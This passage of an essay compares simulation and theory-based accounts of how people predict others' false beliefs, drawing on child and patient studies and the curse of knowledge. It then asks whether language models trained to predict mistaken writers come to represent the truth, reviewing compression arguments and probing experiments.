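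Stich and Nichols suggest keeping Heal's idea without the appeal to rationality. Perhaps some mental processes respond to real beliefs and desires but not to pretended ones, and only research can show which. Simulation would then fail for the mug because imagining ownership doesn't affect people as owning something does. This version can explain any failure after the fact, but a theory-theorist can do the same by saying that people's theory has a gap. To decide between the accounts, Stich and Nichols propose studying people whose own decision-making is impaired. If these people predict others' decisions normally, prediction probably doesn't depend on the mechanism people use to make their own decisions.

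The objection threatens simulation as a general account of how people predict each other, but it matters little in Ann's case, because her error is a false premise that a simulator can easily pretend to accept. The participants with the mugs had examined them. They went wrong because they didn't know how owning a mug would affect them, not because they lacked some fact about the mugs.

### Saxe's argument from error

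*Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) argues that people's errors about other minds lean in one direction, and that they include errors people would not make if they used their own minds to simulate others. Saxe compares these errors to mistakes about motion. When asked where an inner tube will land after it leaves a spiral waterslide, many people draw a path that keeps curving, and almost nobody draws one that curves the other way. Someone who tested a scale model might measure badly, but the errors would fall on both sides of the right answer. Errors in one direction suggest a mistaken theory of motion.

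Her main example comes from an experiment by Ted Ruffman. A child and an adult see two dishes, a round one with red and green beads and a square one with only yellow beads. While both watch, someone moves a bead from the round dish into a bag, keeping the bead covered. The child knows that the bead is green, but the adult doesn't. The experimenter asks the child what colour the adult thinks it is.

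| How a child might answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Simulates the adult and keeps out the real colour | "Doesn't know", or "red or green" |
| Simulates the adult but lets in the real colour | "Green" |
| Applies the rule that people who don't know get it wrong | "Red" |

Most of the four-year-olds said the adult thought the bead was red, and none said yellow. Simulation explains the first two answers in the table but not red, the answer most of the children gave. Saxe concludes that the children were using an oversimplified theory in which being ignorant means being wrong.

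A child has to know that the bead is green to follow this rule, because otherwise the child can't work out that "red" is the wrong answer. But the rule doesn't produce good predictions. If the adult had to guess, and adults guessed red half the time, a child who gave "red" a probability of 0.9 and "green" a probability of 0.1 would lose 1.74 bits on average. A child who hadn't seen the bead and gave each colour a probability of 0.5 would lose only 1 bit.

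Adults make one-sided errors too. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. People claimed responsibility about equally for both, but expected their spouse to claim more of the good events and fewer of the bad ones. If they had relied only on simulation, they should have expected their spouse to be as even-handed as they were. In other cases people are too generous. Saxe mentions Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority, which are famous because participants behaved so differently from how people confidently expect them to.

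Simulationists can again blame the inputs. Saxe agrees that this explains why people attribute their own knowledge to others who lack it, an error known as the curse of knowledge. But it doesn't explain the children's answers about the beads, since a child who had used the real colour as an input would have said "green". A simulationist would also have to explain why the children's inputs were wrong in just this way. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* argues that simulation can account for systematic errors of both kinds, in children and in adults. The reply is most convincing for Milgram's experiment. Someone reading about it at home doesn't feel the pressure the participants felt, and leaving that out would always skew the prediction in the same direction. The reply is less convincing for the beads, because leaving out a feeling wouldn't make a child answer "red"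 instead of "green".

Hybrid accounts explain the bead results better. In one version, people use a theory to decide what to pretend, then use simulation to work out what follows. A child might use the rule about ignorance to decide that the adult thinks the bead is red, then reason from that belief as if it were the child's own. Saxe grants that such an account could explain all the errors, but it gives up the simplicity that made pure simulation attractive. According to the encyclopedia, most researchers now expect both simulation and theory to play a part but disagree about how much each contributes.

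Nichols and Stich themselves moved closer to the simulation view in 2003. They suggested presuming that people use simulation where their predictions are accurate and another method where they are not. Saxe disagrees, because a theory can also be accurate most of the time. Saxe seems right, since people keep rules of thumb because they usually work. A correct prediction of Ann's answer therefore doesn't show which method the predictor used.

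### Facts as reasons

Josef Perner, who devised the false-belief task with Heinz Wimmer, has developed another account with the philosopher Johannes Roessler. They argue that young children explain what people do by the facts that give them reason to do it, without considering beliefs. Sally wants her marble, and it is in the box, so she has good reason to look there. On this view, a three-year-old wrongly predicts that Sally will look in the box because the child works out what it would make sense for Sally to do, given where the marble really is.

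Older children deal with someone else's mistake by supposing that the facts are different. For example, they suppose that the marble is still in the basket and ask what Sally would then have reason to do. Perner and Roessler think adults understand mistaken people in the same way. If the train left at 9:10, there would be good reason to leave the house at 8:50, so we can see why Ann would say "8:50" even though the actual timetable doesn't support it.

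Perner and Roessler's account resembles Gordon's version of simulation, in which the simulator also thinks about the world instead of the other person's mind, but they start with how facts give people reasons. Before a child can imagine having someone else's beliefs, she can understand that the marble being in the box is a reason to look there.

Some evidence fits their account. In 1998 Kevin Riggs and colleagues reported that children who did badly on false-belief tasks also tended to do badly on questions about where something would be if an earlier event had not happened. But this doesn't rule out simulation, because a simulator who knows the marble's location must also set the real situation aside.

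Other findings are harder to reconcile with Perner and Roessler's account. Saxe notes that two-year-olds can already reason accurately about desires that differ from their own, which suggests they consider more than the facts around them. A defender of Perner and Roessler could answer that what someone likes is itself a fact that gives that person a reason. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found that when an actor had not seen a toy move, 15-month-old infants looked longer if she reached for the box where it now was, as if they had expected her to look in the old place. If they were attributing a false belief to her, children don't begin with facts alone. Goldman and Lucy Jordan think the infants only imagined the world as it was from the actor's position, which would be closer to what Perner and Roessler say older children do.

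If Perner and Roessler are right, people must be able to explain actions by the facts before they can understand actions based on errors. On their view, truth has a kind of priority that it doesn't have in simulation theory or the theory-theory. Davidson also gave truth priority, arguing that interpreters must begin by assuming that speakers are mostly right, but his claim was about what makes interpretation possible, not how children develop.

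In either case, facts in general come first, and only as the predictor sees them. A child who wrongly thinks the marble is in a drawer will say that Sally should look there, and will explain this in the same way as a child who correctly thinks it is in the box. An older child does not need to know where the marble is now, either. If she left the room with Sally, she can expect Sally to look in the basket without supposing anything contrary to her own beliefs.

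## How people predict false beliefs with and without knowing the truth

To pass the false-belief task, a child who watches Anne move the marble must work out what Sally thinks and avoid answering with the marble's real location. A child who fails may have had trouble with either. To separate the two, psychologists use reality-unknown tasks, in which the person tested doesn't know the truth when judging what someone else believes.

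### Finding an object through someone's mistake

In *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients* (2007), Apperly, Samson and colleagues describe a version they had made for people with brain damage. It uses silent videos because many of these patients have trouble with language. The participant has to find a green object hidden in one of two identical boxes. Suppose it is in the left-hand box.

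1. A man shows a woman what is in the boxes. The camera angle hides the object from the participant.
2. The woman leaves the room, and the man swaps the boxes. The object is now on the right. The participant sees the swap but still doesn't see the object.
3. The woman comes back and tries to help by putting a marker on the left-hand box.
4. The participant points to the box that they think contains the object.

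The participant can still use the woman's clue, even though she has marked the wrong box. She saw where the object was but didn't see the swap, so she must have marked the side where she last saw it. That was the left, and the boxes have since changed places, so the object is now on the right.

In this task, people infer the object's location from the woman's false belief, so they can't use the location to work out what she believes. They do need to know that she missed the swap. They are like the passer-by who could tell that Ann was wrong without knowing the new time.

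The task shows that people can attribute a false belief without knowing the truth, but it doesn't test whether they can predict one. Before the woman puts down her marker, the participant has no idea which box she will choose, and would lose 1 bit by giving each box a probability of one half. Her belief is always the reverse of the truth, so knowing the truth would help to predict it, as it did with Ben's fast watch. Someone who had glimpsed the object on the right after the swap could have predicted that she would choose the left. A glimpse of the object before the swap would have helped just as much.

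A participant could also pass by always choosing the box without the marker. The researchers therefore included trials in which the man does not swap the boxes, so the woman is right. In other trials she places the marker before the swap, and the participant only has to remember her clue and allow for the swap. If a patient passes these trials but fails when the woman is mistaken, poor memory is unlikely to be the reason.

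### A patient who did better without the truth

A patient known as WBA had a stroke at 56 that damaged his right frontal and temporal lobes. In *Seeing it my way* (2005), Samson, Apperly and colleagues gave him the task just described and a second one in which he knew where the object was. In the second, the man moved the object from one box to the other as WBA watched, while the woman was out. The researchers then asked WBA which box she would open first.

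WBA was right on 11 of 12 false-belief trials when he didn't know where the object was, but on only 1 of 12 when he did. Someone guessing would score that low only about three times in a thousand, so WBA was not guessing. He nearly always expected the woman to open the box that contained the object. He also answered all 12 memory trials in the second task correctly, so he had followed the videos. The researchers showed him the right answer after every trial, and he noticed he kept failing when the woman had been out of the room, but he couldn't work out why.

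He had the same trouble with other states of mind. In one test he had to say what he and three other people watching a football match felt or hoped for. In 14 of his 15 errors about the others, he gave his own view. In the terms of simulation theory, he could not quarantine what he knew or wanted.

However, the two tasks also differ in what WBA had to do. In the first, he saw which box the woman marked and had to interpret her choice, while in the second he had to predict what she would do. He might therefore have had trouble with prediction, whether or not he knew the truth.

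A later experiment makes this explanation less likely. Samson, Apperly and Humphreys added a third possible answer in *Error analyses reveal contrasting deficits in "theory of mind"* (2007). In one of their videos, a woman puts a passport in a pizza box while a neighbour watches through the window. After the neighbour walks away, the woman replaces the passport with scissors. The participant has to say whether the neighbour thinks the box contains a passport, scissors or a pizza. The right answer is the passport. Someone who answers from their own knowledge will say scissors, and someone who goes by the look of the box will say pizza.

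WBA got 14 of the 16 false-belief trials wrong, each time choosing what was really in the box. If he had simply been unable to work out what the neighbour thought, he should sometimes have chosen the pizza. Knowing what was really in the box therefore very probably caused his errors.

A second patient, PF, had damage near the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes and made different errors. All but one were based on the box's appearance. She made all her errors in the first half of the experiment, although nobody had told her how she was doing. PF's errors show that people who have trouble with someone else's belief do not always substitute their own. The standard false-belief task can't reveal this, because it usually offers only the believed location and the real one.

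### Patients who did worse without the truth

PF had also failed the reality-unknown task but passed the one in which she knew where the object was. Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues (2016), in *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage*, found the same pattern in two women, IM and KV, who had damage in much the same area as PF. Their scores on the false-belief trials were the reverse of WBA's:

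| Patient | Object's place unknown | Object's place known |
|---|---|---|
| WBA | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| IM | 0 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| KV | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The two tasks differed in their questions as well as in whether IM and KV knew where the object was, so the results don't establish that IM and KV needed the truth to work out what the woman believed. In the reality-unknown task, the researchers asked where the object was, without mentioning the woman. In the other task, they asked which box she would open. Biervoye and colleagues think that IM and KV could work out other people's beliefs but didn't consider them unless a question drew their attention to the person. IM and KV both said that since their injuries they had misunderstood people more often, mainly when people left their meaning unstated.

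The researchers also point out that the videos give participants different information. When the object is visible, participants see where it was before the woman left and can immediately infer that she believes it is still there. When it is hidden, they know only that she has missed something. This may have made the reality-unknown task harder for IM and KV. But the information they lacked was the object's old location, where the woman believes it still is. This corresponds to the 9:10 in Ann's old timetable, not the 9:40 in the new one.

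Apperly and colleagues tested eleven patients, including WBA and PF, on the reality-unknown task and on a version with a photograph. In the second version, the woman photographs the open boxes, the man swaps them, and he then shows the participant the photograph as a clue. In the earlier "false photograph" story, participants only had to say what the picture showed. Here they have to say where the object is now, so the picture misleads them in the same way as the woman's marker. Four patients did better than chance on both versions, and the other seven did so on neither. Working out the object's location from an outdated belief may therefore take the same ability as working it out from an outdated picture. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were just eleven patients and they all did the belief version first.

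Healthy adults also find the reality-unknown task harder. Biervoye, Meert and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning*, gave shortened versions of both tasks to 124 people aged 18 to 74. Participants were right on 88.2% of the false-belief trials when they didn't know where the object was and on 98.6% when they did. This doesn't show that knowing the truth helps people attribute beliefs, because the reality-unknown task always came first, its question didn't mention the woman, and participants also had to infer the object's location from her belief.

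Biervoye and colleagues also tested 21 patients and found more cases of both kinds. A 74-year-old woman who had had a stroke was right on six of eight false-belief trials when she did not know where the object was, and on none when she did. A 67-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease was right on two of eight trials when she did not know the object's location and on all eight when she did.

Psychologists accept a single case as evidence that two abilities are separate if the patient does abnormally badly on one task and normally on another, and the difference is too large to be chance. Either patient's scores alone might only mean that one task was harder, but a difference in difficulty can't explain both, because WBA did worse on the second task and IM did worse on the first. The cases therefore show that someone can lose the ability to set their own knowledge aside and still be able to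 infer a false belief. They don't show how often healthy people rely on either ability. Strokes also damage large areas of the brain, and WBA had trouble suppressing unwanted responses in tests that had nothing to do with other people, so his difficulty may not be specific to thinking about minds.

### The curse of knowledge

Healthy adults may have a mild form of WBA's difficulty, called the curse of knowledge. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom tested for it in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) with a story about a girl called Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimated the probability that Vicki would look first in each of the four containers.

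Birch and Bloom told one group that the violin was now in the red container, and another only that Denise had moved it to another container. Both groups knew where Vicki had left the violin and that it was no longer there. Unlike the patients' reality-unknown task, this experiment tests whether people who don't know the truth can predict what a mistaken person will do.

The group that didn't know where the violin was gave the blue container an average probability of 71% and the red one 23%. The group that knew gave 59% and 34%. Vicki doesn't know that the violin has moved, so where it went can't affect where she looks first, and the right probabilities are the same for both groups. If she goes to the blue container, as she probably will, the average prediction of the group that didn't know has a log loss of 0.49 bits, compared with 0.76 for the group that knew.

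A third group learned that the violin was in a purple container somewhere else, and showed no such bias. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowing the truth misleads adults when they can see a plausible reason for the other person to act in line with it. For example, Vicki might go to the red container because it stands where she left the violin.

In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) later found a much smaller effect. They measured it as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. They calculated a *d* of 0.469 for the red container in the original study, and a combined estimate of 0.20 from seven experiments of their own with about 3,000 people. Suppose the answers follow a bell curve, and we compare a randomly chosen person who knows where the violin is with one who doesn't.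 The person who knows would give the red container the higher probability in 63% of such comparisons on the original estimate and 56% on the new one, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

When Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt combined their experiments, they found no reliable difference between these groups in the probability they gave to the blue container. In one experiment, people also gave the red container a higher probability when they knew that the violin was in a different container, or when the story didn't mention anyone moving the violin. At least some of the effect may therefore not come from knowing the truth.

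*A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?* (Samuel, 2022) lists three other studies that did find the bias with similar stories. Samuel also found that not knowing the truth can affect predictions. In his version, a man puts a ball in one of four boxes, and someone moves it while he is away. Participants then predicted where the man would look first. Those who had learned only that the ball was in a different box gave more probability to boxes the story had never mentioned than did those who knew where it was. The participants who didn't know may have thought harder about where the ball could be, although that has no bearing on where the man will look.

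The bias in adults therefore seems real but small, and nothing in these experiments suggests that people need to know where the violin went to predict where Vicki will look. The bias may matter more in children. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* raises the question of how much of children's difficulty with the standard task comes from an exaggerated curse of knowledge. According to *Children Are Cursed*, a study of three- to five-year-olds, the younger children showed more of this bias when judging what someone else knew. They showed it only when they knew more than the other person, which suggests that they weren't simply confusing the two points of view. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that young children are as likely as older ones to pass a false-belief task that doesn't require overcoming the curse.

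The curse of knowledge may not be one general weakness. *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (2021) compared false-belief errors with hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once one knows it. The study found both errors but no correlation between them, even though both involve failing to set aside something one has learned.

### Whether people attribute knowledge before belief

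In *Knowledge before Belief* (2021), Jonathan Phillips and colleagues argue that the idea of knowledge is more basic than the idea of belief. They think that people keep track of what others know earlier in life, and more quickly, than they keep track of what others believe. Psychologists have usually assumed the reverse, that people need the idea of belief to understand what it is to know something.

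If they are right, the truth might seem to matter more to prediction, because knowledge, unlike belief, must be true. Anyone who thinks Ann knows that the train leaves at 9:40 must also think that it leaves at 9:40.

In 2011 Drew Marticorena and colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys looked longer, as if surprised, when a person saw which box held an object but then reached for the wrong one. When the object had moved without the person seeing it, the monkeys looked about equally long wherever she reached. They seemed to expect a person who knew where the object was to reach for the right box, but to have no expectation about a person who was wrong about where it was.

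Before children can pass a false-belief task, they too can usually say that someone who hasn't looked in a drawer doesn't know what is in it. Adults answer questions about whether someone knows something faster than questions about whether they think it. A quick answer might not always reflect how people think about minds, since anyone who knows that the train doesn't leave at 9:10 can reject "Ann knows that it leaves at 9:10" without considering Ann. But this shortcut can't explain quick "yes" answers.

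Evidence that people track beliefs automatically has been challenged. In 2010 Ágnes Kovács and colleagues reported that adults' responses to a ball depended on whether a cartoon character believed it was there, although the character's belief was irrelevant to their task. Later experiments traced this effect to a check the researchers had included to make sure participants were paying attention.

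Other findings are harder for Phillips and colleagues to explain, such as the apparent grasp of false beliefs in Onishi and Baillargeon's infants. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues found that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked first towards the place where a mistaken person was about to search. In their films, the object the person wanted had left the scene, so the apes had no real location to ignore. This might explain why the apes did better than the monkeys, though the studies also differed in species and measures.

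Hannes Rakoczy and Marina Proft object that "knowledge" can mean two things here. A monkey or young child may register that someone has seen an object without understanding that people can have different views of the same thing. Rakoczy and Proft accept that this simple ability comes before attributing beliefs, but argue that a full understanding of knowledge develops together with an understanding of belief. Their objection is reasonable because many of the experiments only require the participant to notice who has seen what.

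The order in which children pass these tasks also depends on which belief task researchers use. In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu told American preschoolers that Linda's cat might be in the bushes or in the garage, and asked where they thought it was. They then said that Linda thought it was in the other place, and asked where she would look. More children passed this test than the drawer test. In a later study of Chinese preschoolers, more passed the drawer test. Nobody tells the children where Linda's cat is, so those who pass predict where she will look from her belief alone.

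Even if Phillips and colleagues are right, people don't need to know a fact to judge that someone else knows it. For example, people can think that a doctor knows what is wrong with a patient when they have no idea themselves. Phillips and colleagues treat this as one of the marks of attributing knowledge. Participants in the reality-unknown task likewise start by assuming that the woman knows which box holds the object, before they know it themselves. When they see her miss the swap, they have to stop assuming that she knows.

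Someone who thinks Ann has looked up her train may likewise start by assuming she knows when it leaves. If he knows the new time, he will expect her to say "9:40". To predict "9:10" instead, he has to notice that her information might be out of date, find out what the old timetable lists, and keep the new time out of his answer. IM and KV had trouble with the first step, and WBA with the last. Someone who never learned the new time can skip the last step.

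## What a text predictor gains by storing the truth

Someone predicting Ann's answer has to consider only Ann, but a language model is trained to predict all the writers in its training texts. These may include railway staff who say that the train leaves at 9:40 and travellers who complain that they turned up half an hour early. Once a model represents Ann's belief, also representing the new time doesn't help it predict her answer, but doing so may help with so many other writers that the model learns the new time anyway.

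### Predicting people and being one of them

In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting people's text is harder than being one of the people who wrote it. He was replying to the idea that a model trained to imitate human writing can't become more intelligent than the writers. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The person who made the list could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model predicting the line from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky didn't expect models to do this for very large primes. He argued that text can be easy to write and very hard to predict, so a model can keep lowering its loss after it becomes as capable as the writers.

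Some readers objected that being a person also involves predicting the world, which is just as hard to do perfectly. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to reject the supposed ceiling, and the example of the primes is enough to do that.

But a harder task doesn't necessarily require the facts that a writer has missed. Suppose the person who made the list thinks that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13, and writes the line "8,827, 91, 97". Predicting the last two numbers by calculation requires finding that 91 × 97 = 8,827, which is true and takes some work, but it doesn't require representing the fact that 91 isn't prime. A predictor that also represented 91 as prime would expect 91 and 97 once it had found them, whereas one that represented 91 as composite would first have to infer that this writer takes it for a prime.

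Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed that a good enough predictor could become much smarter than a human, but replied that the loss alone doesn't determine how it makes its predictions. A model might do its most useful thinking to work out what a person would say, or it might do that thinking by predicting the person's words. He proposed comparing how well a model predicts the outcome of a news story directly with how well it does by predicting a person who reasons about the outcome step by step. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from imitating human reasoning.

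A similar distinction applies to facts. One model might store 9:40 as a train's departure time and use it to predict what anyone who has been to the station will write. Another might have learnt only that railway staff write "9:40" and that people with the old timetable write "9:10". The two could give every text the same probability and so have the same loss.

### Whether predicting words has any tie to truth

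The computer scientist Murray Shanahan made a more basic objection in 2022. He wrote that a language model "just models what words are likely to follow from what other words". He concluded that its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether those words are true, though he accepted that it can store knowledge the way an encyclopedia does.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a model trained only to predict the next word might do so by keeping track of what is true. They compare it to an investor who cares only about her profit but needs beliefs about the firms she invests in to make that profit. Concluding that she has no such beliefs because profit is all she cares about would confuse her goal with how she reaches it.

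This answers the claim that a text predictor can't track truth. How far the comparison with an investor supports the claim that it will track truth depends on how long the investor plans to hold the shares. Someone who plans to hold them for twenty years has to know whether the firm will make money, but someone who plans to sell on Friday needs to know what other investors will think of the firm that day. If they are all going to be wrong, she does best by predicting their error. A model is often in the second investor's position, because many writers repeat one another instead of reporting what they have seen.

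Levinstein and Herrmann point out that some situations put little pressure on a creature to form accurate beliefs, and some even favor having no beliefs at all. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

### Fifty authors and a thousand facts

A made-up case shows when storing the truth is useful. Suppose fifty authors have each answered the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, whose true answers follow no pattern. Each answer takes one bit to record, so a system that keeps a separate table for each author needs 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 bits.

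Now suppose that each author is wrong about 5% of the questions, independently of the others. The system can store one table of true answers, which takes 1,000 bits, and then record where each author departs from it. Since departures are rare, an efficient code needs on average only

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.286 bits

for each answer. For 50,000 answers, this comes to about 14,300 bits, or 15,300 with the shared table. The system has saved more than two thirds of the space by storing the truth, although every author gets some of it wrong.

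The system can build this table without checking any answers against the world, by taking the majority answer to each question. The chance that half or more of the fifty authors are wrong about the same question is less than one in a billion billion. But this also means that no one can tell from the authors' answers whether the table records what is true or what most people think.

If all fifty authors make the same errors, storing the truth no longer saves space. A single table of what they say takes 1,000 bits and predicts every answer perfectly. A system that stored the truth instead would need another 286 bits to list the questions that everyone gets wrong.

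In a third case, 25 authors are right about everything and the other 25 share the same errors. The system needs one table of answers, a list of the disputed questions, and one bit per author to record which group they belong to. The table could hold the correct answers, with the shared errors in the list, or it could hold the misinformed group's answers, with the corrections in the list. Both options take the same space, and both store the truth and the errors.

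| How the authors err | Cheapest storage | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| No shared answers | Fifty separate tables | 50,000 |
| Each on 5% of questions, independently | The truth, plus each author's exceptions | about 15,300 |
| All on the same 5% | The common opinion | 1,000 |
| Half on the same 5%, half never | One table, the disputed questions, and each author's side | about 1,340 |

The saving also depends on how often the authors are wrong. If they erred independently on 20% of the questions, storing the truth and the exceptions would take about 37,100 bits. If they erred on half, their answers would be no better than coin tosses, and storing the truth would save nothing.

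Training reduces log loss, not storage, and a large model might have room for a separate table for each of fifty authors. A model with only those tables couldn't predict a fifty-first author's answers, and would lose 1 bit on each. If the new author also errs on 5% of the questions, a model with a shared table of correct answers would lose only 0.286 bits on each. So storing the truth can lower the loss on new authors even when storage is unlimited, provided that they make their errors independently. If they repeat everybody else's errors, the common opinion predicts their answers better.

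Unlike the answers in this example, real facts are often connected. The rules of subtraction give the answers to any number of problems, so a model that has learnt them doesn't need to store each answer. A careless pupil's random slips follow no rule, so they take a lot of space to store. But a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger is following a rule that is at least as short as the correct one.

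### Random errors and consistent ones

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how models treat these two types of error. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training texts, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In others, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

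Krestnikov compared the probability a trained model gave to the correct solution with the total it gave to all the wrong solutions his program could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50%. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a false rule. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution in this test, partly because they gave some probability to errors that were not in their training text.

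Krestnikov repeated the experiment with larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. He also added a third type of error, in which the answer was off by an amount that depended on the last digit of a number in the problem.

| Wrong solutions in the training text | Share given to the correct solution |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| One false rule | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| Errors that depended on a digit in the problem | 43.1% to 44.7% |

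The models therefore favoured the truth only when they could not learn to predict the errors. Krestnikov couldn't tell whether the models with the lowest figures had moved towards the errors or had just become less sure of the correct solution. When he compared the correct solution with only the wrong one the rule would produce, the correct solution still got about 65% in a model with 474 million parameters.

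When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions, the models usually preferred the false rule. They did so in 72% of comparisons with three wrong solutions for every two correct ones, and in 90% with four wrong solutions for every correct one.

These results fit the storage argument, but Krestnikov did not find that storage explains them. He varied the number of constants a model had to store to apply a false rule, from 1 to 64. If models avoided errors because errors take up space, the share of the correct solution should have risen with the number of constants. In the model with 86 million parameters, it was 55.6% with one constant and 51.3% with 64. The one-constant rule is also an exception to the general pattern, since it was a single consistent rule and the model still slightly favoured the correct solution. That rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, and Krestnikov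 has no tested explanation for why this made a difference.

The preference for correct solutions did not make the models better predictors of their training texts. Exactly half of the solutions in those texts were correct, so a model that assigns a probability of 0.59 to a correct solution coming next has an average loss of 1.02 bits on that prediction, compared with 1 bit for a model that assigns 0.5. Learning how to solve the problems did lower the loss, because it let a model predict the correct half of the text.

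### Authors who are right about many things

Krestnikov's problems gave no clue to who had solved them. Real texts usually contain clues to who wrote them, and if there are two groups of authors, a system needs only one bit to record which group an author belongs to. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn to separate truth from falsehood by identifying an author's group. Truthful authors tend to resemble one another, for example in writing formally and agreeing on certain facts, so a model that recognises the group can predict that its members will be right about other things too.

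To test this, they invented up to twenty arithmetical operators, each with two possible meanings, and chose at random which one to count as true. For example, an operator might truly mean addition and falsely mean subtraction, so that 3 and 2 gave either 5 or 1. Each line of training text named an author and gave an equation by that author. The researchers trained small models on two versions of this text:

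- In the version with a truthful group, authors A and B used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and C and D used it at most 20% of the time.
- In the version without one, each author was right about a different set of operators, so being right about one operator said nothing general about an author.

Joshi and colleagues then trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer would be true, using the model's internal activity just before it answered. They trained the probe on half the operators and tested it on the other half. It scored higher when there was a truthful group, whether the text used 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators. Without such a group, its scores varied more between runs. The researchers concluded that a model's activity separates true from false only if truthful authors have something in common.

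In a second experiment, the models learnt how some new authors used three of four operators and had to predict how those authors would use the fourth. When the training text contained a truthful group, the models expected a new author who had been right about the first three to be right about the fourth, and one who had been wrong to be wrong again. Without a truthful group, they mostly gave false answers even for the most reliable new author, because the known author most similar to this one was wrong about the fourth operator.

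The researchers also trained probes to read both answers to an equation from a model that had learnt from a truthful group:

| Author the model was predicting | Probe finds the true answer | Probe finds the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| D, usually wrong | 92.7% | 96.4% |
| E, mixed | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| F, mixed | 97.8% | 90.8% |
| G, usually right | 100% | 79.3% |

Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation succeeded only about 46% of the time in the comparison for true answers and 25% in the comparison for false ones. The model's activity therefore carried information about the correct answer even when it was predicting an author who would probably give the wrong one. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the model computes both answers and then selects the one that suits the author. If so, it represented the correct answer while predicting the error. But the probes don't show that it used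 the correct answer to predict D, and a model that computed only the false answer might have predicted D just as well. Computing both was useful because the model also had to predict A and B.

"True" may also be the wrong word for what these models learnt. The researchers chose the true meanings at random, and in the first experiment A and B were the mirror image of C and D. Nothing in the text distinguished the truthful group from the other, so swapping the labels would not have changed what the models learnt.

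Joshi and colleagues found some evidence of a general tendency in Alpaca, an early chat model. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Training Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions raised its rate of true answers to the others from 39% to 74%. Training it on false answers lowered the rate to 10%. The questions were about unrelated facts, so Alpaca can't have learnt the new answers from the old ones, and the training must have changed something more general. The change may have been fairly shallow, since the researchers note that "no" is often the right answer in this set.

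### An error as a clue to other errors

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later tested a simpler version of the idea, using training text without named authors or differences in style. Each line made two unrelated statements, such as one about a country's capital and one about a person's nationality. In some lines both statements were true, and in the rest a random answer replaced each correct one.

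A model can use the first statement in a line to infer whether the line is true or false, and so how much to rely on the facts it has stored when it predicts the second. If true and false lines are equally common and there are many possible answers, this saves about 1 bit per line. If 99% of the lines are true, it saves only 0.08 bits. Even at 99%, small models learnt to do this. They memorised the facts within about the first 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500 batches, a probe could suddenly tell true lines from false ones, and at about the same time the models began to give the correct answer a lower probability in false lines.

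A predictor can also use the truth to work out where a speaker's information comes from. Suppose Ann says her Friday train leaves at 8:10, and the predictor has stored the fact that it now leaves at 8:25. It can infer that she is using the old timetable, and so expect her to give the old time of 9:10 for Saturday's train. The correct time for Friday has helped it predict her mistake about Saturday, without its using the correct time for Saturday. It could have done without the correct Friday time too, if it had recognised that 8:10 appears only in the old timetable.

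A text predictor's gain from storing the truth depends on whether false statements tend to occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. Two events from the same article were about twice as likely as chance would predict to both be marked as not having happened. This is weak evidence about misinformed writers, because an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place also adds to the count.

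Their test of Llama 3, which Meta had trained on ordinary text, is more relevant. When a statement about which language someone speaks followed two false sentences, the model gave the correct answer less than a quarter of the probability it gave after two true ones. If the statement was true, the model's prediction loss was therefore about 2.2 bits higher.

Ravfogel and colleagues define the true answer in the artificial texts as the one that appears frequently in training, so the models could have learnt to recognise unusual answers. If most of the training text repeated a popular misconception, the same mechanism would lead a model to classify someone who corrected it as unreliable.

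### Models that have never met the correction

The most direct way to find out whether a predictor needs a fact that the speaker lacks is to train one without it. In 1890, nearly all physicists thought that light travelled through a substance called the ether, an idea that physicists abandoned in the following century. Training a model only on text written before then could show whether it can predict what those physicists wrote without having read that they were wrong.

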